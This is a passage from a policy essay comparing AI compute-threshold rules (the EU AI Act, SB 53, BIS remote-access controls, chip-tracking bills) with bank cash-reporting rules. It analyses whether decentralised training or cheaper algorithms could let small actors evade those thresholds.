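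Few banks complied with the cash-reporting rules until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports. Egan and Heim therefore want regulators to impose real penalties early. They also suggest paying whistleblowers and creating an international body like the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). To catch developers that split a project among compute providers, they want the providers to compare customers, perhaps using cryptography that reveals only the customers they share. They hoped that company ownership reports would help expose shell companies, but the Treasury has since ended those reports for American companies.

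The plan was meant to impose little burden by covering few customers, but one suggestion in it would cover many more. In January 2021, President Trump had ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify the identity of account holders, to hinder hackers. Egan and Heim proposed combining that order with their plan, so that all customers would face light identity checks and the largest would face thorough ones. A student renting one chip might then have to prove her identity. The original plan included this option before any developer had tried to evade a compute threshold.

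### How much is 10^26 FLOP?

Several laws use 10^26 FLOP as their threshold. To see what that involves, take the Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second, and suppose that it achieves 40 percent of its top speed:

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the thresholds in this section work out as follows:

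| Training computation | Chips needed to finish in 90 days | Time needed on one chip | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 7,900 years | $139 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 790 years | $14 million |
| 10^23 FLOP | 32 | 8 years | $139,000 |

These figures leave out staff and failed experiments. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much computation as the training itself.

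A student who rents one chip for a weekend spends about $96 and uses about 7 × 10^19 FLOP. She would need 1.4 million times as much compute to reach the 10^26 threshold. Reaching the lowest threshold would cost $139,000, which a university laboratory, a small company or a wealthy hobbyist could afford.

### Developers that report on themselves

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP, including how they protected the model and what their safety tests found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, so the first American compute rule already had a threshold within reach of a small laboratory. This threshold was probably lower because a fairly small biological model might help someone design a dangerous pathogen, rather than to prevent evasion.

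The order also required owners of computing clusters to report any with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines that treat training compute above 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers of these smaller models have lighter duties, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data.

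The guidelines also exempt most people who adapt someone else's model. They generally become responsible for it as a developer only if they use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. A hobbyist who spends a few hundred dollars adjusting a large open model uses far less than that.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must report critical safety incidents to the state. The heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, will oversee the law.

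If computation became so cheap that a student could afford 10^26 FLOP, she would cross the first threshold, but her revenue would still be far below $500 million. The heavier duties would not apply to her unless lawmakers changed the revenue test. No threshold for cash reports excludes people in this way.

These laws also differ from the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) because a developer reports on its own models and no intermediary has to collect information about customers. Rules for cloud providers and chip sellers are closer parallels.

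### Checks on people who rent chips

The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal came closest to covering individuals. It would have required American cloud providers to record each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses, however little the customer rented. Providers would have had to ask all customers, including Americans, whether they were foreign. The proposal would also have required reports on foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

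The rule's identity checks came from Trump's 2021 order against hackers, and its reports on AI training came from Biden's 2023 order. The rule had therefore gained a second purpose before it took effect. The Biden administration left office without finishing it.

Commerce has since dealt with foreign data centres through their chip suppliers. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued a rule on remote access that took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting the chips in third countries.

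National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces the problem to October 2023, when BIS restricted the export of chips to third countries if they were meant for Chinese companies, but did not say whether this included chips those companies would only rent. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of advanced chips, and data centres there rented computing power to Chinese customers.

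This is the best example so far of the ratchet argument's second and third steps in compute. Customers found a way around a restriction, and the government extended it to cover them. But these customers were companies renting chips by the hundred or thousand, so the restriction expanded from buyers to large renters and remained far from covering individuals.

The rule measures capacity in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each input. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or in a group of countries under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold at about 750 H100s and counts 22 countries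 in the group, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

At $2 per chip-hour, 750 chips cost about $13 million a year. They would take almost 11 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so the rule covers much smaller operations than the American training thresholds do.

A Malaysian data centre renting 800 H100s to a company owned by a Chinese group could not avoid the BIS rule on remote GPU access by providing 400 of them from a second building if the two sites share work as one system. Capacity at such "linked data centers" counts together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Banks must similarly add up a customer's cash deposits at different branches.

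It is less clear whether a data centre must also add together the chips rented by unrelated Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the threshold as access for "a company", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies" and advises the industry to comment on how the total is calculated. If separate customers count together, 751 small firms renting one chip each could bring a data centre under the rule.

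Businesses other than the restricted companies do most of the checking. Suppliers have to keep records of a data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a data centre's refusal to give enough information is a warning sign that the supplier has to resolve before going ahead.

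A data centre can't easily show that none of its customers is Chinese-owned without asking all of them. A Danish start-up renting ten chips there might therefore have to name its owners, even though the rule isn't aimed at it. Bank customers who had done nothing unusual came under scrutiny in the same way, but this rule involves much less information and doesn't require routine reports to the government on every customer.

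The rule may not last in its present form. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and lawyers doubt its authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to tell companies that providing computing power was not an export. BIS had also supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, which suggests it thought it lacked that power. BIS now says that renting the chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, a position Morrison Foerster calls contestable. Data centres already above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence.

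Export controls on chips can already affect individuals. They depend on a chip's performance, regardless of quantity, so a person who takes a single H100 to China needs a licence. In 2023 the performance limit was low enough to include a gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090. Similarly, the first BSA rules required private travellers to report large sums of cash at the border. Both duties apply to moving something across a border, so a person who keeps the chip at home has nothing to report.

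### Bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would make it easier to find chips after export. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possible methods: inspecting the buyer's premises, having companies attest to where the chips are, or having each chip send a signal that reveals its location. The semiconductor industry's trade group called such tracking "potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could do it.

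The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips exported to foreign countries or transferred within them (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). It sets no minimum number of chips, but it would not apply to a chip that stays in an American home. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, chipmakers would have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. This duty is much like a bank's duty to file suspicious activity reports (SARs).

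The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of the most powerful chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill with two other bills, one of which, the Match Act, concerns chipmaking machines. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century, so all three will probably become law.

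Two other bills deal with cloud services. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department clearer power to regulate remote access to chips. It passed the House in January 2026 but had not passed the Senate by mid-November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access*. The Cloud Security Act would let cloud providers voluntarily report to the department suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, as the news agency IANS reported in *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 similarly lets banks volunteer information.

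Nvidia has started to go further than the law requires. Mint, citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia has indicated it would not sell to customers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. It will also require some foreign cloud companies to use software that can track where its chips are. Banks that worry about penalties similarly drop customers the rules allow them to keep.

The main rules and bills compare as follows:

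| Rule or bill | Threshold | Who reports or checks | About whom or what | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for biological models | Developers | Their own models | Revoked January 2025 |
| Commerce's cloud proposal, 2024 | None for identity checks | American cloud providers | Foreign customers | Unfinished when Biden left office |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Developers | Their own models | Duties began August 2025 |
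| EU guideline on general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP | Developers | Their own models | Published July 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Developers | Their own models | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million revenue | Developers | Their own models | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Remote-access rule | 12 million TPP, about 750 H100s | Chip suppliers and foreign data centres | Companies from China and other restricted countries | In force since November 2026 |
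| Chip Security Act | Any covered chip sent abroad | Chipmakers | Location of chips and suspected diversion | In the planned defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Left to Commerce | Left to Commerce | Foreign users of remote computing | Passed the House only |
| Cloud Security Act | Not applicable, since reports are voluntary | Cloud providers | Suspected misuse by foreign adversaries | Introduced June 2026 |

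### Which way have the thresholds moved?

The general American training threshold has not fallen since 2023. That year's executive order set it at 10^26 FLOP. Days earlier, Egan and Heim had suggested starting at the level of GPT-4's training compute, estimated at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or a fifth as much. California and New York kept 10^26 and added revenue tests. The order's much lower threshold for biological models ended when the order was revoked.

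The June 2023 draft of the EU's AI Act had no requirements based on computation, as Egan and Heim noted at the time. The final law introduced the 10^25 threshold, and the Commission's guidelines added the one at 10^23. The Commission had suggested 10^22 during its consultation but raised the figure, which spared developers of smaller models.

Export controls have loosened in some ways and tightened in others. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing licence applications for certain chip exports to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The November rule extended the controls to rented computing power, but it also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 and nobody had ever enforced. Ending that system also removed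 a control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

A fixed threshold can also become stricter as computation gets cheaper. If the price of computation halved every two years (an assumed rate), the cost of renting enough compute for 10^26 FLOP would fall from $139 million to about $17 million in six years. Inflation has reduced the real value of the $10,000 cash threshold by about the same factor, eight, since 1972. At the assumed rate, the rental cost would take about 27 years to fall to $12,000, which a private person might be able to pay.

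## Can large AI training be split among small actors, as cash deposits can?

In step 2 of the ratchet argument, people move to transactions or actors too small for a rule to cover. Depositors could do this easily. Developers can also divide a training run among many small participants, but this is much harder, and the largest well-documented run of this kind used about 0.5% of 10^26 FLOP. Small actors can get a capable model more easily by waiting until training one takes less computation, or by downloading one that a large company has released.

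### Why cash splits so easily

The dealer who split $1 million into 106 deposits could divide the cash however he liked, because banknotes are interchangeable. Once in the banks, the deposits still added up to $1 million. They were also independent of each other. If a helper went on Tuesday instead of Monday, or a bank turned him away, the other 105 deposits were unaffected.

In principle, a training run can be split just as cash deposits can. The 32,000 chips that could perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days could belong to 4,000 people with eight chips each. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the world's stock at the equivalent of 15.7 million Nvidia H100s, so 32,000 would be about 0.2 percent. Much of that stock is outside the leading developers' hands, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

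However, the 4,000 shares depend on each other. During training, the chips analyse a batch of data and work out small changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They then combine their changes and start the next batch from the updated model. The chips normally do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. A participant can't do her share of batch 1,000 until the others have finished batch 999.

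An individual can't do the whole training run slowly on one chip either. It would take 7,900 years, and Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who starts later with better chips and methods can still finish first.

### Slow links, small memories and people who leave

Inside a data centre, special cables carry the changes between chips. Over home internet connections, the exchange would take far longer than the computation. Epoch AI uses the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. If a participant uploads 60 million bits a second and each parameter takes 32 bits, sending and receiving one full set of changes takes

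2 × 671 billion × 32 ÷ 60 million ≈ 716,000 seconds ≈ 8 days

The model needed about 235,000 such updates, so training it this way would take about 5,000 years.

Memory is another obstacle. The simplest way to share the work is to give every participant a complete copy of the model, but a large model doesn't fit on one chip, let alone a gaming card. Developers can instead give each participant a few layers, but the participants then have to pass intermediate results to each other for every batch, which adds traffic to the slow links between them.

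Machines also fail. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report that Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, even though Meta owned all 16,384 chips. Volunteers can also switch off their computers at any time, and in ordinary training software one missing participant stops everyone. An organiser who accepts strangers also has to check their work, since a participant might copy someone else's results or send in damaging ones.

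### Talking less often

Decentralised training means training one model on computers in many places, joined by ordinary network links. Several methods reduce the amount of data the computers must exchange. In one, DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. Its inventors trained for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cut the data sent by a factor of 500. Participants can also send each number less precisely, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for later.

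The saving in bandwidth is largest for companies with several data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) gives the connection speeds that two sites need to keep their chips busy 90 percent of the time when training a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second steps. Ordinary training needs 183 billion bits a second, while the paper's method needs 3 billion, or 0.75 billion with heavier compression. Even the lowest speed is about 12 times a typical home upload speed.

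But the participants pay for talking less often. Going from one site to eight does as much harm to the model as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI extends this pattern to 10,000 sites and gets a sixfold penalty. The rule behind that figure is

penalty = 1.5^(log₈ of the number of sites)

By this rule, 4,000 holders of eight chips each would face a penalty of about 5. They would need five times as many chips to match a model that one data centre trains with 10^26 FLOP, and the extra holders would raise the penalty again. Allowing for that increase, the run would take roughly 30,000 holders with 240,000 chips in total. Renting these for 90 days at the $2 an hour assumed earlier would cost about $1 billion instead of $139 million. The rule comes from comparing one site with eight, so it may be far off for thousands. Even so, launderers charge perhaps 5 to 15 percent, while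 splitting this run into small pieces would multiply its cost by about seven.

Splitting training into a few large pieces is much cheaper than splitting it into many small ones. With eight sites, the penalty of 1.5 would bring the total rent to about $208 million, or $26 million per site. Egan and Heim's worry about developers buying from several providers at once is therefore realistic. But each provider would still have a customer spending $26 million, who would be hard to overlook and very different from a student renting one chip.

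*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that spread a training run over several of their own sites from communities that train over the internet. The companies have a reason to do this that is unrelated to regulation, since a single site may not have enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a run that would draw 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Such a run would still have one owner and occupy a dozen enormous buildings, so a government could find it about as easily as a run at a single site.

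### How large are the runs so far?

A common rule of thumb puts a model's training computation at 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Applied to the published figures, or using Epoch AI's own estimates for INTELLECT-1 and Grok 4, it gives:

| Model | Participants | Parameters | Computation | Share of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 14 approved sites with 112 H100s | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 0.06% |
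| Consilience | Approved sites | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 0.3% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | About 17 at a time, open to anyone with the hardware | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 0.5% |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 330 machines, mostly with consumer chips | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 0.03% |
| Grok 4 | One company | Not published | 5 × 10^26 | 500% |

Training Grok 4 took about a thousand times as much computation as training Covenant-72B. Grok 4's training run is the largest for which Epoch AI gives an estimate, but newer models have probably used more.

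In that run, described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each participant trained for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging model changes compressed by a factor of more than 146. This kept the chips busy about 94.5 percent of the time, with upload speeds of no more than 110 million bits a second. A validator program scored each contribution by whether it improved the model, and rejected those that seemed copied or careless.

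The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects where guessing gets about 25 percent. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, scored 65.6 percent but did better on several other tests. The comparison slightly favours decentralised training, because developers had better training data by 2026 than Meta had in 2023. *ImportAI 449* (2026) judged that people would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it a bit old-fashioned now.

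Anyone could join the Covenant-72B training run without permission, but each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are recent data-centre chips. Participants were therefore more like small data-centre operators than people with a computer at home. At least 70 contributed over the run, with no more than 20 counted in any round.

Pluralis-8B is better evidence about individuals. Its developers divided the model into seven stages, so that no participant had to hold all of it, and compressed the data passing between stages to about a hundredth of its size. Training continued over 40 days as machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The system got 63 percent as much training out of its chips as a data centre with H100s would have.

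The contributed chips were weak, however, and not all 330 machines took part at once. The run processed about 170,000 tokens a second, or the useful output of about 22 H100s. At that ratio, reaching 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would take very roughly half a million such machines, and a larger model would be harder to divide among them.

Splitting the work did not eliminate the middlemen in either case. Pluralis-8B had an "Authorizer", a single service that admitted machines and assigned them to a stage, and its developers stored copies of the model during training. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their results through storage run by Cloudflare, a large American internet company. Thousands of computers training a model need continuous coordination, while a dealer's helpers need only an instruction and some cash. These services could therefore become a new chokepoint.

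Participants also may not get the model. Nobody who held one stage of Pluralis-8B had all of its parameters, and Avraham and colleagues see this as a way to keep the model's value within the network that trained it. Structuring would likewise be much less attractive to a dealer who had to leave his money in a common pool.

Claims about the size of decentralised training runs need some care, because parameter count doesn't measure computation. *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, from TAO Daily, an outlet that promotes such projects, calls Orion-100B the largest decentralised run ever announced. It has the most parameters, at 100 billion, but it used only 48 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. Even at their full theoretical speed, these chips would need about a year to match the computation used to train Covenant-72B.

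### Could decentralised runs reach the threshold?

Epoch AI thinks the technical problems are solvable even for the largest models, partly because slow links matter less for bigger models. When a developer divides a model's layers among participants, doubling the width of the layers doubles the data the participants have to exchange but quadruples the computation they do between exchanges.

The main doubt is whether organisers can attract enough chips. The compute used in decentralised runs grew about 20-fold a year between 2020 and 2025, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts the growth can last that long and expects no catch-up this decade. The 2026 runs support this view. A 20-fold increase on the previous year's largest run would have been several times 10^24 FLOP, and neither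 Covenant-72B nor Pluralis-8B came close.

Decentralised training could reach a fixed legal threshold more easily than it could catch up with the frontier, which keeps moving. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 210 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B, an increase that takes less than two years at 20-fold growth a year. Past projects give some idea of whether enough people would join. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers for research on proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second at its peak. A network of that size would need about 16 months to perform 10^26 FLOP. Bitcoin's network, which pays its participants, has equipment worth about $30 billion, and Epoch AI calculates that the same money could buy enough AI chips for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Decentralised runs above the threshold are therefore conceivable, but unlikely unless contributors expect to earn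 something.

Reinforcement learning is one kind of training that is already easier to split. A model attempts many problems, and the developer adjusts it to favour the attempts that worked. The computers making the attempts don't have to exchange changes with each other, and they can use a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date. For INTELLECT-2, the company Prime Intellect combined attempts from more than 800 machines, and the machines making attempts used four times as much computation as those adjusting the model. If developers do more of their training this way, splitting it will become easier. But INTELLECT-2 started from an existing model with 32 billion parameters, which someone had to train first.

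### Getting the same model with less computation

A small actor who can't assemble 10^26 FLOP may eventually get the same capability with less, because researchers keep finding better algorithms and training data that reduce the computation needed each year. Banking has no close counterpart. The dealer would have to be able to buy the same house with a smaller deposit each year, until the deposit no longer needed reporting.

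A fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers fewer of the models with a particular dangerous capability as developers learn to train them with less compute. Inflation has the opposite effect on the $10,000 threshold, making it stricter.

Estimates of the speed vary widely. If the computation needed falls by a constant factor each year, the time for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to become available at 10^24 is

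years = log(100) ÷ log(yearly factor)

The estimates come from two collections. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists several, including two by Ho and colleagues. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis from a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, adds two much higher ones. Chips get cheaper as well. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite research showing that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years. The last column combines the two trends:

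| Yearly fall in computation needed | Estimate | From 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP | Until rent falls from $139 million to $12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 4.2 years | 6.5 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 1.7 years | 3.0 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 years | 2.1 years |

Cheaper chips alone would take about 27 years to bring the rent down that far, so better methods matter much more on any of these estimates.

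### Why do the estimates differ so much?

The 3-fold figure and MIRI's figures partly measure different things. The 3-fold figure covers 2012 to 2023 and only the main phase of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. MIRI's figures cover 2023 to 2025, include later phases, and measure how quickly someone can reproduce a capability that a leading model already has. Catching up is generally easier than improving the best models, since followers know the goal is achievable and can learn from the leader's outputs.

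Estimates also depend on the method. For each of several scores on a combined set of tests, MIRI's researcher found the models that had reached that score with record-low computation and measured how fast the record fell. The results ranged from about 2-fold a year at one score to about 30,000-fold at another, and some rested on only a handful of models released within months of each other. The median across the scores was 16-fold, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. MIRI's overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

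A reader of the version on the forum LessWrong, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, caused the high figures. When the researcher removed both, the weighted average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the reader withdrew that point. Other objections are stronger. Developers may tune newer models to do well on the tests. Newer models also often do more computation when they answer, which offsets part of the computation saved in training.

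Epoch AI's writer guesses that training methods improve about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2- to 50-fold, but says the evidence is poor. Developers often don't publish how much computation they used. Some statistical models also assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. One critic calculated that correcting this assumption could lower one of the estimates of progress by as much as a factor of nine.

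Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is one of two likely sources of progress that matter especially for individuals. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of a larger language model's abilities and used 3 percent of the computation. But somebody has to build the larger model first, and distillation alone doesn't make the small model better than the larger one. A person who distils a company's model has to use it heavily, which gives the company a chance to notice.

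The other source is methods that help large runs more than small ones. One study found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* also notes that some advances bring little benefit, or even do harm, at small scale. Someone with a few chips would get only part of the gain from these methods. The last column of the table therefore probably overstates what a private person could train, though it is hard to know by how much.

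### Large developers get there first

Pilz and colleagues argue that falling costs have both an access effect, in which more people can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, in which everyone gets more performance for the same money. In their notation, a model's performance is *p* = *f*(*i*), where *i* is the money spent on training computation and *f* improves over time.

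Suppose that training a model that can find serious security flaws in software costs $100 million today, and that the cost of training a given model falls tenfold every year (both figures are invented). After two years, a company with $1 million could train such a model, and after four years, so could a hobbyist with $10,000. By then, a developer still spending $100 million would have a model that would have cost $1 trillion at the start, so the hobbyist would be as far behind that developer as before.

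Leading developers spend more on training each year. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Leading developers also keep many of their methods secret, so smaller ones don't get every improvement.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". New dangers will usually appear first in those developers' models. Before others catch up, governments and developers can identify the dangers and prepare for them, for example by repairing the flaws that hobbyists will later be able to find with their own models.

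This gives some reason to expect compute rules to keep applying only to large actors. If a government mainly wants early warning, it can raise the threshold as frontier training runs grow and ignore individuals. Only a government that wants to keep a particular capability from everyone permanently faces pressure to regulate individuals as costs fall.

The argument has weak points, which Pilz and colleagues mostly acknowledge. The leaders lose their advantage once further performance stops being useful. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget now barely improves accuracy. A better model also doesn't always protect against a worse one. If a small model could help someone design a toxin, a more powerful model might still fail to find the antidote in time.

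Some specialised models take little computation to train. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in less than three days. Models for designing biological agents might need similarly little. If so, large developers would not necessarily have them first, and even the 10^23 threshold for biological models in President Biden's order would have missed them.

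### Using a model that someone else trained

Most people who want a capable model use or adapt an existing one instead of training their own from scratch. Some developers publish their models' parameters, which anyone can download, run and modify. The developer can't take them back or stop a particular person from using them.

A user can adapt such a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on examples of the task. This costs much less than the original training. After training Covenant-72B on 1.1 trillion tokens, Lidin and colleagues fine-tuned it on 14.8 billion more to turn it into a chat model. By the same rule of thumb, this took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1.3 percent of the original computation. At $2 a chip-hour, an individual could have done this for about $9,000, and many useful changes need far fewer examples.

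Users can also improve results by using more computation when they run a model. Models that reason at length before answering do better on difficult problems, and a user can have a model try a problem many times and keep the best answer. A threshold for training computation doesn't include this added computation.

Running a model is much more like depositing cash than training is, because the work is easy to split. Someone with 10,000 questions can send 100 each to 100 computers and collect the answers. The computers don't have to communicate with each other, and if one fails, she loses only its share. Each computer needs enough memory to hold the model, and many home computers don't have enough for the best models, but she can rent suitable machines from several companies. A rule on the computation used to run models would therefore be much easier to get around by splitting than a rule on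 training.

According to Epoch AI, the most capable free, downloadable models lagged the leading closed ones by an average of only four months between January and May 2026, on an index that combines many tests. Epoch AI had earlier put the lag at three months. The lag is longer in some fields. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities, where the best downloadable model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The lag was about seven months on a test of understanding furniture assembly from photographs.

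These figures may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on public tests with results on private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and found that the public tests underestimated the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to the four-month figure, the true lag would be nearly eight months. The paper also warns that tests can overstate the lag, because testers sometimes use hosting companies that run the downloadable models badly.

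Even eight months is shorter than any time in the table for the training compute a capability needs to fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP. For now, individuals get new capabilities mainly because large developers give them away, and much less because anyone has split a training run or learned to train with less compute. A government that wanted to slow this spread would have to deal with those developers, some of them in other countries, before it had any reason to watch people with a few chips.

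## Would governments extend compute rules to small actors?

Evading compute rules by splitting up a large training run costs so much that the risk of evasion alone gives governments little reason to regulate people with a few chips. But financial reporting also expanded because of inflation, fear of penalties, easy official access to records, international pressure and a terrorist attack, and each of these has some counterpart in compute. Most of these pressures would extend the rules to more companies long before they reached individuals, unless a government wanted to keep a dangerous capability from everyone.

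### More models above a fixed threshold

A fixed FLOP threshold covers more models as computation gets cheaper, much as inflation tightened the threshold for cash reports. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will have crossed two widely used thresholds by the end of each year. These are their median forecasts and 90 percent intervals:

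| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

The median forecast is that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP will more than triple in the two years after 2026. Epoch AI projects similar growth, from about 30 such models by the start of 2027 to over 200 by the start of 2030.

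Kumar and Manning started with the total computation used for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assigned 30 to 40 percent of it to training models for release and divided that share between large and small models using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90 percent of the share. The method reproduces the actual counts for 2020 to 2023 within its 90 percent intervals, but this is a weak test because they had fitted it to data from those years. Their database also leaves out less notable models, so their median estimates are probably somewhat low.

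This growth would come from smaller AI companies, or from companies already covered releasing more models. It would not bring in individuals soon. Even if the price of computation halved every two years, renting enough for 10^26 FLOP would still cost about $70 million at the end of 2028, down from $139 million.

A longer list of regulated models could also lead governments to narrow their rules. Kumar and Manning suggest lighter duties for less risky models, or excluding some models. A government could also tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that a rule covering only models within a factor of ten of that run would capture 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with no upward trend. This would work much like adjusting the $10,000 threshold for inflation. But a model of a given size would drop out of the rules as the largest training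 runs grew, even if it was still dangerous.

As training methods improve, though, a regulator who wants to keep covering a particular capability has to lower the threshold. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a proposal for strict international limits on AI, would let a new agency lower the threshold to compensate for better algorithms. According to Kumar and Manning, the EU's AI Office can already move its threshold up or down. The Treasury has similar freedom over the cash threshold but has seldom used it.

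### Would cloud providers report too much?

A bank can be fined for failing to report a launderer but not for reporting an innocent customer, so it reports when in doubt. Takáts modelled this incentive, and a cloud provider would have it too if a government fined it for failing to report a dangerous customer. How much the provider over-reported would depend on what it had to report.

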